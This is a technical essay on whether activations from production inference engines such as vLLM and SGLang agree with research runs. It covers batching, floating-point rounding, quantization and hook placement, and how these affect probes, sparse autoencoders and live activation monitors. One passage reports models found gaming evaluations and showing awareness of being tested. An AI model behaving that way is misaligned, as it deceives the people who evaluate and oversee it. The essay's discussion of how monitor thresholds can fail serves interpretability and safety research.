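# Can activations from production inference engines be trusted for interpretability research?

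## What a served activation is and how a research run differs

A large language model computes many intermediate numbers as it predicts the next piece of a text. These numbers, grouped into vectors, are the model's activations. Interpretability researchers study them to find out what information the model holds at a given point and which parts of the computation produce an answer.

Most interpretability results come from research runs, in which a researcher runs a model's published weights in ordinary code written with PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks, and picks the number format and batch size. Companies that offer a model to the public instead use an inference engine, a program built to answer many users' requests quickly. Two of the leading open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. A served activation is a vector that such an engine returns. With the same weights and exact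 arithmetic, the research run and the served run would give identical vectors. But computers round numbers, and engines heavily rearrange the computation for speed, so the vectors differ. Researchers disagree about how much that matters.

The disagreement matters in practice because monitoring tools now read activations in live products. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) cites misuse detectors inside Google's user-facing Gemini and Anthropic's trials of activation-based classifiers on production traffic.

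### One prompt in a research run

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates its library for experiments on model internals with the prompt "The truth is the" and Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model's tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, here one per word plus a marker for the start of the text. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The residual stream at each token position starts as this vector and passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its output.

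Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a block called the MLP. In attention, the layer projects a normalized copy of the stream into queries Q, keys K and values V. It compares each position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and mixes the values according to the resulting weights, softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where d is the length of a key vector. The MLP then works on each position separately: it expands the vector to 14,336 "neurons", applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down to 4,096 numbers. With r for the stream that enters the layer, the whole of it is

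r′ = r + Attention(norm(r))

r″ = r′ + MLP(norm(r′))

and r″ goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, a final normalization and one more matrix turn the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A researcher accesses these quantities with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a chosen part of the model runs. The hook can copy or overwrite the tensor (the array of numbers) that passes through. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues overwrite three neurons of layer 16 with the value 10 at the last token, and the model then completes a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

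Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods and grouped them under ten representatives, seven of which hook the model just after the MLP. The other three need attention scores, the query, key and value projections, or the router that sends tokens to sub-networks in some models. Some methods read at one depth and write at another within a single pass. One of them compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored "condition" vector and, if the two are similar enough, adds a refusal-inducing vector at layers 15 to 23.

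Researchers use three tools for much of their work on activations. One is the probe, a small classifier, often just a weight vector and a threshold, trained to read a property from activations. For example, a researcher might train a probe on activations from true and false statements, then use it to score new text.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Many features correspond to concepts a person can name, so a researcher can look up which ones are active on a given token.

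Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from the same place in another run. If the output moves toward the other run's output, the replaced activation helps cause the difference between the two outputs.

### The same prompt on a serving engine

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025. The engine tokenizes "The truth is the", gives the request an identifier and puts it in a waiting queue. At each step, a scheduler picks the requests to run, the model makes one forward pass over all of them, and the engine appends the new tokens and removes finished requests. The scheduler first picks requests that are already generating text, then fills the remaining room with new prompts. Our five tokens might therefore share their forward pass with part of a long document and forty half-finished chats, and the mix of requests changes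 at the next step.

In that forward pass, the engine joins the tokens of all requests into one long sequence rather than a batch of separate prompts, and attention masks keep each token from attending to other requests. In exact arithmetic, the requests would therefore have no effect on each other. In practice, the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can change the last digits of the result.

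The first pass over a prompt, called prefill, processes all five tokens at once and produces the first new token. It also stores every token's keys and values in the KV cache, which vLLM divides into blocks of 16 tokens, so this prompt occupies one block. The model then generates the remaining tokens in decode steps. Each step runs the model on only the newest token and reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the cache. Prefill is limited by how fast the GPU can do arithmetic. Decode is limited by how fast the GPU can load the model's weights, because each step loads all of them to process just one token per request. This is why engines decode many requests together.

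Because memory and time are limited, a production engine does not always compute a whole prompt in one pass. Under the defaults described in vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning*, the scheduler splits a long prompt that does not fit into the step's token budget into chunks, which the model processes in separate steps. If cache space runs out, the engine drops a request's cached entries and recomputes them later. If two prompts begin with the same long passage, the engine computes the passage's keys and values once and reuses them.

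A model too large for one GPU must be split across several, which affects what a hook captures. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every layer's weights, and the GPUs add their partial results together. A hook in the wrong place on a tensor-parallel model captures only one GPU's part. The interpretability company Goodfire had this problem with Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model spread over eight GPUs. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes Goodfire's solution, which is to capture the residual stream just after the MLP's output is added, when the GPUs have already combined their results.

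The hook may also fail to run. Engines record the whole sequence of GPU work as a "CUDA graph" and replay it, which saves the time a CPU would spend launching GPU programs one by one, but the replay does not call Python functions such as hooks. Some tools turn the recording off, which slows decoding. IBM's vLLM Hook plugin instead builds the capture into the recorded graph (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *vLLM Hook v1*).

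A researcher who studies a finished conversation usually feeds the entire transcript through the model in one prefill pass, which computes the activation for, say, the tenth word of the model's reply. During the live conversation, the engine computed that activation in a decode step, using cached keys and values, in a batch nobody recorded. In theory, both methods produce the same vector. Goodfire generated its texts beforehand and collected activations from prefill alone, which is faster and sufficient for training an SAE. A monitor that runs while the model is writing uses activations from decode.

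### Number formats

A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its scale, and mantissa bits that set its precision at that scale. Research runs often use fp32 when the model is small enough, but both research runs and inference engines commonly use a 16-bit format.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Gap between neighboring values just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
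| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

FP8 formats have one sign bit and either 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits or 5 and 2. 4-bit formats have only 16 codes. Because both formats are so limited, engines use them with separate scale factors.

The gap between neighboring bf16 values grows with their size, which matters for a running sum like the residual stream. Between 256 and 512, the gap is 2. If one entry of the stream is 300 and a layer adds 0.5, the bf16 result is still 300, so the layer's contribution to that entry is lost. In fp16 the gap in that range is 0.25, and the result is exactly 300.5. But fp16 overflows above 65,504, while bf16 can represent much larger values.

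A model's stated number format does not determine how an engine rounds, because a GPU program can keep a value in fp32 during computation and round to bf16 only when it writes to memory. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a hook placed in the middle of such a program can force an extra rounding, although hooks at most of the positions they tested on vLLM left the model's output bit-for-bit identical.

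### Repeatability, agreement and identity

People who ask whether served activations are faithful may mean any of three properties, and a vector can have one without the others.

Repeatability means that the same request gives the same numbers each time. vLLM's *Reproducibility* says that this is not guaranteed by default, for the sake of performance, and that even with the right settings it is guaranteed only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version. For a live server, the setting is batch invariance, which keeps a request's numbers from depending on what else is in the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* warns that this setting may slow the engine down.

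Agreement means that the activations match those of a reference run. A common measure is the relative L2 distance, which is the length of the difference between two vectors divided by the length of the first. Engine developers also have reason to worry about agreement, because draft models, the small models that guess a large model's next tokens to speed it up, often take the large model's activations as input. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that training draft models on activations from Transformers, Hugging Face's PyTorch library, can cause a whole class of bugs because those activations do not quite match vLLM's. His solution is to train on vLLM's activations. This makes the engine the reference, whereas an interpretability researcher would more often choose the PyTorch run.

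Identity means that the tensor is the quantity its name suggests. In the Transformers library, "hidden states" are the outputs of each layer, which for a Llama model means the residual stream. In vLLM, a Llama layer returns two tensors, `hidden_states` and `residual`, and `hidden_states` holds only the MLP's output. The engine adds the two to get the residual stream in the next layer's normalization step, where it can run the addition and normalization as one GPU program.

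Suppose a researcher moves a hook from Transformers to vLLM and still saves the layer's first output. If the residual stream is the two-entry vector (3.0, −1.0) before the MLP and the MLP adds (0.5, 0.2), the stream after the layer is (3.5, −0.8). The hook returns only the MLP's contribution, (0.5, 0.2). With batch invariance switched on, it returns exactly the same values on every repetition, but their relative L2 distance from the vector the researcher wanted is 0.88. By comparison, rounding a number to bf16 once changes it by at most about 0.4 percent.

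Repeating the request would never expose this mistake. Comparing the result with a research run would, provided the research run's hook is correct, but the researcher could still mistake the gap for severe numerical noise. This is an easy error to make at the last layer. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the manual page for a built-in feature that saves activations to disk, says the final layer's output is saved without the model's output normalization. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* says some models normalize the last hidden state before returning it. Two people with working software can therefore save "the last hidden state" of the same model and get vectors that look nothing alike, because only one of them saved the normalized version.

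Identity also includes which request and token an activation belongs to. An engine's forward pass produces one long stack of vectors from unrelated requests, so a tool has to split the stack by request and work out each vector's position in its own text. Goodfire's engineers found that a sequence-length field in SGLang has different meanings in prefill and decode. A tool that doesn't account for this may assign an accurate activation to the wrong token.

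On a default vLLM server, a correctly placed hook may return slightly different vectors for the same prompt at different times, each close to the fp32 research run. Identity holds and agreement is good enough for most purposes, but the vectors are not strictly repeatable. Turning on batch invariance makes them constant, but there is no reason to expect them to be any closer to the research run, since the engine still computes in bf16 with its own programs.

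### Why researchers turn to serving engines

These are reasons to stay with the research run, and for a long time most of the field did, but this meant studying small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those published since February 2023 worked on models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent. They attribute this partly to engineering. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory in a 16-bit format, and the experimenter has to make hooks work with a model split across machines.

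Some behavior seems to appear only in very large models. In 2026 Read and colleagues identified evaluation gaming in GLM-5 (roughly 750 billion parameters) and awareness of being tested in Kimi K2.5 (roughly one trillion), but did not find the same in smaller models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave this as a reason for building vLLM-Lens, a plugin that reads and modifies activations inside vLLM. Its researchers also wanted to stop having to generate text with vLLM and then reload the model in Transformers to examine its internals, which was a common routine.

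The institute measured speed by having OPT-30B, an older open model, complete 1,000 prompts while the software saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens finished 8.1 times faster than plain Transformers and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular research library. It was also 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of NNsight, though a revised version of NNsight then in development was about as fast as vLLM-Lens on a single GPU. Saving the activations slowed vLLM by about 20 percent. The developers acknowledge that they ran these tests on the cluster for which they had tuned their own tool, so the exact ratios deserve some caution. The difference from Transformers is less surprising, since they estimate that vLLM is generally about ten times faster.

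Running three lie-detection probes over 371 role-play samples took just under two minutes on Gemma 3 27B with two GPUs, 4 minutes and 26 seconds on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 with sixteen, and 5 minutes and 43 seconds on GLM-5 with twenty. GLM-5 ran in FP8, so a researcher who wants a reference run for those activations must first decide which format the reference should use.

SAE training requires even more throughput. Goodfire wanted activations for 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would take about a year. The modified SGLang engine processed 14,000 tokens per second on one eight-GPU machine, which cuts the job to six hours on ten machines.

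The faster tools capture less of the model. The institute acknowledges that vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream, and Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the plugin's own description, refers users who want other hooks to the source code or to more flexible libraries. vLLM's built-in extraction has a similar scope and by default saves activations only for prompt tokens. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, by the developers of a rival tool, reports that vLLM's feature produces 37 tensors per request on the model Qwen3-4B, while their own tool makes roughly 438 captures per forward pass because it also covers the attention projections and the inner parts of the MLP.

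Many projects therefore split the work between a research run and the production engine. In the procedure that Ko and colleagues recommend, a researcher first finds the relevant layers and attention heads outside vLLM, then lists them in a configuration file that tells the engine where to read activations in the deployed model. Their sample file for an IBM Granite model lists 41 heads by layer and number. The file carries over these locations, but any threshold or steering vector the researcher derived along the way was fitted to activations from the research run, so it will work on the engine only as far as agreement and identity hold there.

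## Three views on whether served activations can be trusted

People who work with activations take three positions on the differences between a research run and a served one. Some regard the differences as rounding noise that most methods tolerate. Others suspect that a served model, especially one with compressed weights, is not quite the same model the researcher studied. A few treat the engine's computation as the real one and attribute any disagreement to the research run. These positions conflict less than they seem to, partly because the people who hold them have looked at different kinds of change.

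### The differences are rounding noise

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, argues that a researcher can train a probe on prompts under one batch size and number format and deploy it under another. Rounding moves a probe's score slightly, up for some prompts and down for others. Suppose the probe flags any prompt that scores above 0. If a prompt scores 2.3 in the research run and 2.28 on the engine, the probe flags it both times. The result can change only for a prompt that scored almost exactly 0 in the research run, and a good probe gives few prompts a score that close to 0.

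The model's choice of next token is much more sensitive to batch size than a probe's verdict is, because the model picks from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens and the top two often have nearly equal scores. In Khatri's tests, changing the batch size changed the chosen token about fifteen times as often as it changed a probe's verdict. Once one token differs, the two runs produce different text, so a probe applied to the reply receives different input. Khatri therefore does not count a resulting change in verdict as a failure of the probe. For operators who need stable verdicts on generated text, Khatri suggests making the engine batch-invariant, recomputing the activations of the finished text in a controlled pass, or at least measuring how often verdicts flip.

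Khatri also sets aside cases where the number format cannot represent the activations. For example, Gemma 3 4B overflows in fp16 and returns "not a number" for most of its activations. The right response is to reject such data.

Khatri ran these tests in PyTorch, with batches of 4 to 16 and unquantized models of at most 8 billion parameters. Khatri acknowledges that production batches or a model split across GPUs may use different GPU programs. Applying the conclusion to a busy vLLM server is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one for ordinary dense models, because vLLM rounds to the same formats.

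Judging by what they build, the developers of research plug-ins for vLLM seem to share Khatri's view. In announcing *vLLM-lens*, the UK AI Security Institute cites speed, model size and the convenience of running probes in the middle of an automated audit. The limitations it lists concern which activations the plug-in can reach, not whether they match those from Transformers. Ko and colleagues built their plug-in after a colleague commented on the question "Do your techniques work on vLLM?", and they answered with a working interface and a series of demonstrations. Their procedure for moving a method from a research run to vLLM does not include comparing the two sets of activations.

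Someone has stated the assumption openly, at least for the model's outputs. In the vLLM forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, a user asked why vLLM's log probabilities differed from those of Hugging Face's code. The reply was that different GPU programs round somewhat differently, that this usually does not affect quality, and that anyone in doubt could compare benchmark scores. When the user switched to fp32, the differences almost vanished.

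There is also a practical argument. For a trillion-parameter model, a researcher's alternative to slightly noisy activations may be no activations at all.

### A served model may be a different object

Khatri kept the published weights, but many providers round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time. Duan (2026) warns in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* that the SAE features researchers find in a full-precision model "may no longer be the features the deployed model actually uses".

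Engineers usually accept a quantized model if its benchmark scores and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stay close to the original's. Both measure output, and two models can predict text equally well but represent it differently inside. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a particular feature still responds to the same things. In one case reported by Duan, rounding weights to 7 bits improved perplexity while nearly a fifth of the active features degraded.

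A degraded feature still sometimes tracks the original feature, so its old label is partly right, and a researcher who looks up that label has no sign that the rest is wrong. On this view, the only safe course is to repeat the analysis on the quantized weights.

Even a direct comparison of the two models can mislead, as Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, shows with the "refusal direction". Researchers estimate this direction by averaging a model's activations over n harmful prompts and subtracting the average over n harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili had compared the directions from a full-precision model and a quantized copy and found a cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Varshney objects that the figure is uninterpretable unless the reader knows how closely two estimates from the same unquantized model would agree. If a researcher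 splits the prompts in half and estimates the direction from each half, the expected cosine is about

1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here d is the number of entries in an activation, and ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages divided by the typical spread of a single entry within each group. Varshney measured ρ at one layer of a small Qwen model and got 61.3. With n = 256 and d = 1,536, κ is about 627 and the expected cosine is 0.994. Sampling alone therefore produces disagreement of roughly the size that Chhabra and Khalili saw. Since they did not report n, nobody can tell whether their cosine of 0.996 is higher than the cosine expected between two noisy estimates. Varshney concludes only that the 0.996 figure doesn't show whether quantization moved their direction.

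Duan's evidence makes a stronger case for retesting SAE features than for retesting probes. In a companion paper, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that probes trained on the original model mostly kept working after quantization but often failed after fine-tuning (further training of the model). One possible reason is that a probe adds up evidence from the whole activation, so it can tolerate changes that blur many individual features. Duan acknowledges that the work on features simulated quantization by plain rounding, while deployed models often use more careful methods, and that it did not test whether blurred features still have the same causal effects.

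### The deployed run is the one to explain

Engineers have acted on this third position more than they have argued for it, and applying it to interpretability is again an inference. Its clearest source is vLLM's Speculators project. Schmitt-Ulms takes the training data for the project's draft models from vLLM to avoid mismatch bugs. A deployed draft model reads only vLLM's activations, so activations from any other program are slightly wrong as training data.

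A team that takes activations from an engine does not necessarily hold this view. *SpecForge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the same kind of training, uses SGLang because it is faster. The paper describes the Hugging Face code that others use as designed for general-purpose training and correctness.

Reinforcement learning offers a closer parallel. An inference engine writes sample answers, and a separate training program uses them to update the weights. The two programs load identical weights but assign different probabilities to the same token. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the trainer then treats the samples as its own model's output, although they come from a slightly different distribution. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) keeps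 the engine's probabilities, which were the ones used to choose the tokens, separate from those the trainer recomputes.

The same reasoning applies to activations. Suppose a served model refuses a request because "No" narrowly beats "Yes", but "Yes" narrowly wins in the research run. A researcher who patches activations in the research run to find the cause of the refusal is studying a run with no refusal. Sending the text back through the same engine may not solve this. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that vLLM's and SGLang's built-in functions for scoring existing text use a different code path from generation and return probabilities that are biased relative to those that produced the text.

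One difficulty is that "the deployed computation" varies with server load and engine settings. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, relays the AI company Thinking Machines' explanation that served results vary mainly because server load changes the batch size. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that switching only the attention program inside one engine changed the generated text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts. If the refusal depended on how many other people were using the server, a complete explanation would have to include that. But most researchers instead want to know why the model was so close to the boundary between refusing and complying, and either run can help with that.

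The research run is also not necessarily faulty when it disagrees with the production engine. *Vosti* (2026), which describes a system for specifying and checking deterministic inference, reports that prefill and decode in one of SGLang's attention implementations use different numerical algorithms, and notes that such differences need not indicate engine bugs. Likewise, a difference in rounding does not make the research run faulty, though returning the wrong quantity would.

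### Which run is the reference

Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) uses Transformers as the baseline for five inference engines, so any gap counts as the engine's deviation. Schmitt-Ulms does the reverse, with the engine as the baseline. Readers often cannot tell which software a study used. *Inference for Reasoning Models* cites a survey of 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally; among those that released no code, only about 36 percent named the engine.

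"The research run" does not refer to one fixed set of numbers either. In the paper on *nnterp*, a library for interpretability experiments, Dumas (2025) treats Hugging Face's code as the reference and criticizes TransformerLens because its rewritten models do not match that code numerically. But Hugging Face's code also changes. In version 4.54 of its Transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers began returning a single tensor instead of a tuple, and Dumas reports that this silently broke many interpretability experiments. Transformers can also produce different results for the same text depending on whether it processes the tokens one by one or all at once. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026) compared the two methods on a model with FP8 activations whose layers send each token to 8 of 256 sub-networks. The methods selected different sets of sub-networks at 31 percent of the token-and-layer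 combinations.

A researcher who asks how a model's weights encode the truth of a statement wants a result that doesn't depend on which program runs the model. So the natural reference is the run closest to exact arithmetic, usually the published weights in fp32. A served activation is then a measurement with some error, and the researcher only needs to know whether that error is small compared with the effect being studied.

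A company that monitors live conversations needs its probe to be right about the activations its engine produces, including the effects of quantization and bugs. The engine is the reference, and the research run is a convenient source of training data. Blum and colleagues design for this purpose, treating monitors as extensions of the serving system that an operator can switch on or off for each request. The company must also check the probe's threshold on the engine. If quantization shifts every score by the same amount, the probe still ranks prompts in the same order, but a fixed threshold now misclassifies some of them. In a case Varshney constructed with artificial data, accuracy fell from 73.5 to 55 percent, while AUROC, a standard measure of how well a probe ranks examples, did not change.

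An auditor who wants to check that a provider ran the model it sold cannot use the provider's run as the reference, because that is the run in question. The auditor's own PyTorch run would differ from an honest provider's by rounding, and any tolerance for rounding might also let through a slightly cheaper model. One solution is to use a written specification as the reference. *Sable* (2026) defines, down to the last bit, the function that two Qwen3 models should compute. For the model with sub-networks, it even specifies that the lower-numbered one wins when two tie. The auditor can then require an exact match, but the provider has to compute this function instead of the one its engine would normally compute.

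### The questions in dispute

Which run to compare against depends on the researcher's purpose. How much the runs differ and which methods are sensitive to the difference are factual questions. Most of the disagreement is over six such questions.

- How large is the noise when the weights are identical, and does it grow with depth or with production-size batches? Khatri's argument needs it to stay well below the margins on which a method relies.
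- Does quantization only add more noise, or does it change what a feature or direction responds to? If it only adds noise, a researcher may be able to carry results over with a new threshold. If it changes the features, the analysis has to start again.
- How often does rounding send a token to a different sub-network in a mixture-of-experts model? Such a switch replaces part of the computation, so reassurance from dense models may not carry over.
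- Does the engine return the tensor that the method needs? A fused kernel, one GPU program that does the work of several, may never write the wanted quantity to memory, and tolerance for noise is no help to a researcher who has captured something else.
- Do causal results survive the move to an engine? A probe only reads activations. Patching changes them and then looks at the model's output, where near-ties are common, so a result can be fragile even where probes are stable.
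- What does repeatability cost in speed and hardware? If it is cheap, operators can remove batch noise and stop arguing about it. If it is expensive, they need to know how much noise each method can take.

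## How batching and number formats change activations when the weights are the same

A computer rounds after each addition, so a total can depend on the order of its terms. Take the bf16 numbers 256, 1 and 1. Since bf16 values in this range are 2 apart, 257 falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258. The usual rule for ties picks the neighbor whose last mantissa bit is 0, which here is 256. Adding the second 1 has the same result, so

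(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

In mathematical terms, floating-point addition is not associative.

Real GPU programs, called kernels, use more precision than this example. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) inspected the machine instructions of the main kernels in vLLM. They found that matrix multiplication takes bf16 inputs but keeps the running total in fp32 until it writes the result to memory. In fp32, both orders above give 258.

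Two orders of addition therefore usually lead to the same stored value, but not always. If one order gives an fp32 total of 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003, the kernel stores 256 in the first case and 258 in the second.

This is rare for any one number, because a bf16 gap of that size contains 65,536 fp32 steps. But a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B computes tens of thousands of numbers per token, and one changed number alters every sum that uses it in the next matrix multiplication. More numbers then round differently, and after a few layers the two runs can have largely different rounding errors. This would explain Khatri's finding that changing only the batch size moved bf16 activations about as far as switching from fp32 to bf16 did.

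Differences in activations start when a kernel adds numbers in a different order, and 16-bit rounding between kernels makes them large enough to matter. Zhu and colleagues conclude that this rounding causes the instability and that the arithmetic inside the kernels contributes very little. They are right about the size of the differences, but rounding is repeatable, so a kernel that always added in the same order would store the same bf16 values every time.

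### How batch size changes the order of addition

A large GPU has over a hundred cores. A fast kernel is designed to keep them all busy, so how it divides the work depends on how many tokens are in the batch. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in the post that Willison relayed, explain how this affects the three operations in a layer that add up many numbers.

**Normalization** divides a token's vector by its root mean square, which for Llama 3.1 8B requires summing 4,096 squares. With a few hundred tokens in the batch, each core can handle whole vectors and add each one's squares in a fixed order. With four tokens, that would leave most cores idle, so a kernel may split each vector among several cores and then combine their partial sums. This changes the order of addition, so the total may differ slightly, which rescales the whole vector.

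**Matrix multiplication** computes each output number as a sum of thousands of products. Each core usually computes one tile of the output, for example 128 by 128 numbers. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 such tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU, so the kernel may split each sum across several cores. Batch size also affects which hardware instruction is fastest. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, and one built for fewer rows may add the products in a different order.

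**Attention** adds up contributions from all earlier tokens. In a decode step, each request has only one new query but may have thousands of cached keys and values. If few requests are running, the kernel splits each cache among several cores. It might sum a 1,000-token cache as four groups of 250, then as two groups of 500 when more requests arrive. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) traces this in kernel code where the batch size sets the number of splits, and therefore which cached tokens go into each partial sum.

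With tensor parallelism, the GPUs' partial results must also be added together. According to *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), standard engines choose the method for this addition based on how many bytes the GPUs have to send for the batch.

The content of the other requests in a batch does not matter. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) varied the other texts in a batch and never saw them affect the request under study, though the batch's shape did. A request's position in the batch usually makes no difference either, because most standard kernels that process tokens separately are insensitive to it (*CoRun*, 2026). However, *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that changing a text's position changed GPT-2's output scores by about 0.00001, which never changed a classification.

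Some changes in batch size have no effect. In Cankaya's prefill tests, the differences disappeared for texts longer than about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the matrices were already so large that the engine used the same kernels regardless of batch size. In decode, neighboring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, but less often as the text grew. A researcher who checks for batch effects by prefilling long documents may therefore find none and wrongly expect the same in a live conversation.

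Reading the code is not enough to tell whether two kernels will give identical results. Xin and colleagues found that two tile widths for the same attention kernel gave different values for 31 of 32 log probabilities, while 18 settings of a different kernel gave bitwise identical results.

### Server load or racing threads

A common explanation for varying results is that GPU threads add their contributions as they finish, in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) attributes the order of addition to thread scheduling, and the Thinking Machines post quotes a passage from it as an example of this view.

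Thinking Machines argues that the explanation is mostly wrong. The order in which threads finish affects a sum only if the kernel uses "atomic adds", which let cores add to a shared total as they finish. Kernels can usually avoid these with little loss of speed, and the forward pass of a language model typically contains none. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times and got the same result to the last bit. It also computed one row of a product alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed, but each was the same on every run.

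On this account, an inference server is deterministic given the full set of requests it is processing, but a user controls only their own request. The others arrive unpredictably and change the batch size, which changes how the kernels divide the work and therefore the user's numerical results.

The company tested this with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a mixture-of-experts model. It requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman", each 1,000 tokens long, at temperature 0, which makes the model always choose the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they split between 992 that gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 that gave it as "New York City". When the company used kernels that add numbers in the same order at every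 batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

This shows that a fixed order of addition is enough to remove the variation. It doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because the replacement kernels would also have removed any atomic adds in the operations they replaced. The count of 80 may not apply to dense models, because rounding in a mixture-of-experts model can also send a token to a different expert.

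Cankaya's experiments are a better test because they leave the engines unmodified. Repeated runs in vLLM and Transformers gave bitwise identical results when the GPU model, software, number format, tensor parallelism and batch size were all fixed, without special settings for determinism. For vLLM, Cankaya compared only log probabilities, but these would be very unlikely to match bit for bit if the activations had varied between runs.

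The one exception was some kernels that unpack integer-quantized weights. These kernels use atomic adds, and repeated runs with them differed. Kimi K2 Thinking was among the affected models, so even recording every batch would not make its activations repeatable on the setup Cankaya tested. Goodfire collected activations from this model too, but used a different engine.

Load also affects answers on ordinary benchmarks. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server, its answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems (2.5 percent) in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions.

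### GPUs, attention backends and library versions

Researchers often run a model on different hardware from the company that serves it, which can change activations more than the batch does. Cankaya ranked the causes roughly by size. Number format and quantization had the largest effect, followed by the attention backend (the set of kernels that computes attention) and then the GPU model. Batch size, the number of GPUs that share each layer, and the choice between prefill and decode had the smallest effects. Pipeline parallelism had no effect because it only moves numbers from one GPU to the next.

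Two A100 cards from different cloud providers gave identical results, so the differences between GPUs come from their design and not from individual chips. Each generation groups products in its own fixed way inside its matrix units. An A100, for example, adds eight products at a time to the running total. GPUs also compute exponentials and reciprocals from built-in tables that vary between generations.

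Software updates can have a large effect on activations. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B changed by 1 to 5 percent, and the difference grew with depth. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 on the same type of GPU changed nothing. A research run may therefore differ more from one done last year than from a served run on the same software.

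Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) show in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* how much such differences can change an answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "Did England lose a game in the 1966 World Cup?"

| Engine | Attention backend | GPU | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 0.3775 | 0.6224 |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 |
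| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 0.5622 | 0.4378 |

Rounding in the number format can account for the change from 38 to 56 percent. The difference between the two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which comes to −0.50, 0 and 0.25. These are all multiples of 0.125, the gap between bf16 values from 16 to 32, which suggests that the model stores its final scores in bf16. If it does, a few steps of rounding are enough to move the probability by 18 points. The activations may have changed much less than the probability did.

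The research run can also add rounding at this last stage. In the vLLM forum thread *Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment*, the user's Hugging Face script computed its final log probabilities in fp16, while vLLM reported its values with finer precision. Part of the gap between them therefore came from the script.

### How much a finer format helps

Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in vLLM under 12 combinations of GPU type (L40S or A100), GPU count (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in bf16, fp16 and fp32, always choosing the highest-scoring token.

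The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most. On the math competition AIME 2024, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 settings was 9.15 percentage points in bf16, 5.74 in fp16 and zero in fp32. AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation in bf16 was only about 1 point. The text was much less stable than the accuracy. Over 90 percent of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point in bf16, compared with 2.2 percent in fp32.

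Reasoning models are especially sensitive to changes in batching and number format because they write long answers and their top two tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. In one example, the probabilities of "know" and "have" were 49.75 and 43.91 percent in one setting and nearly equal in another.

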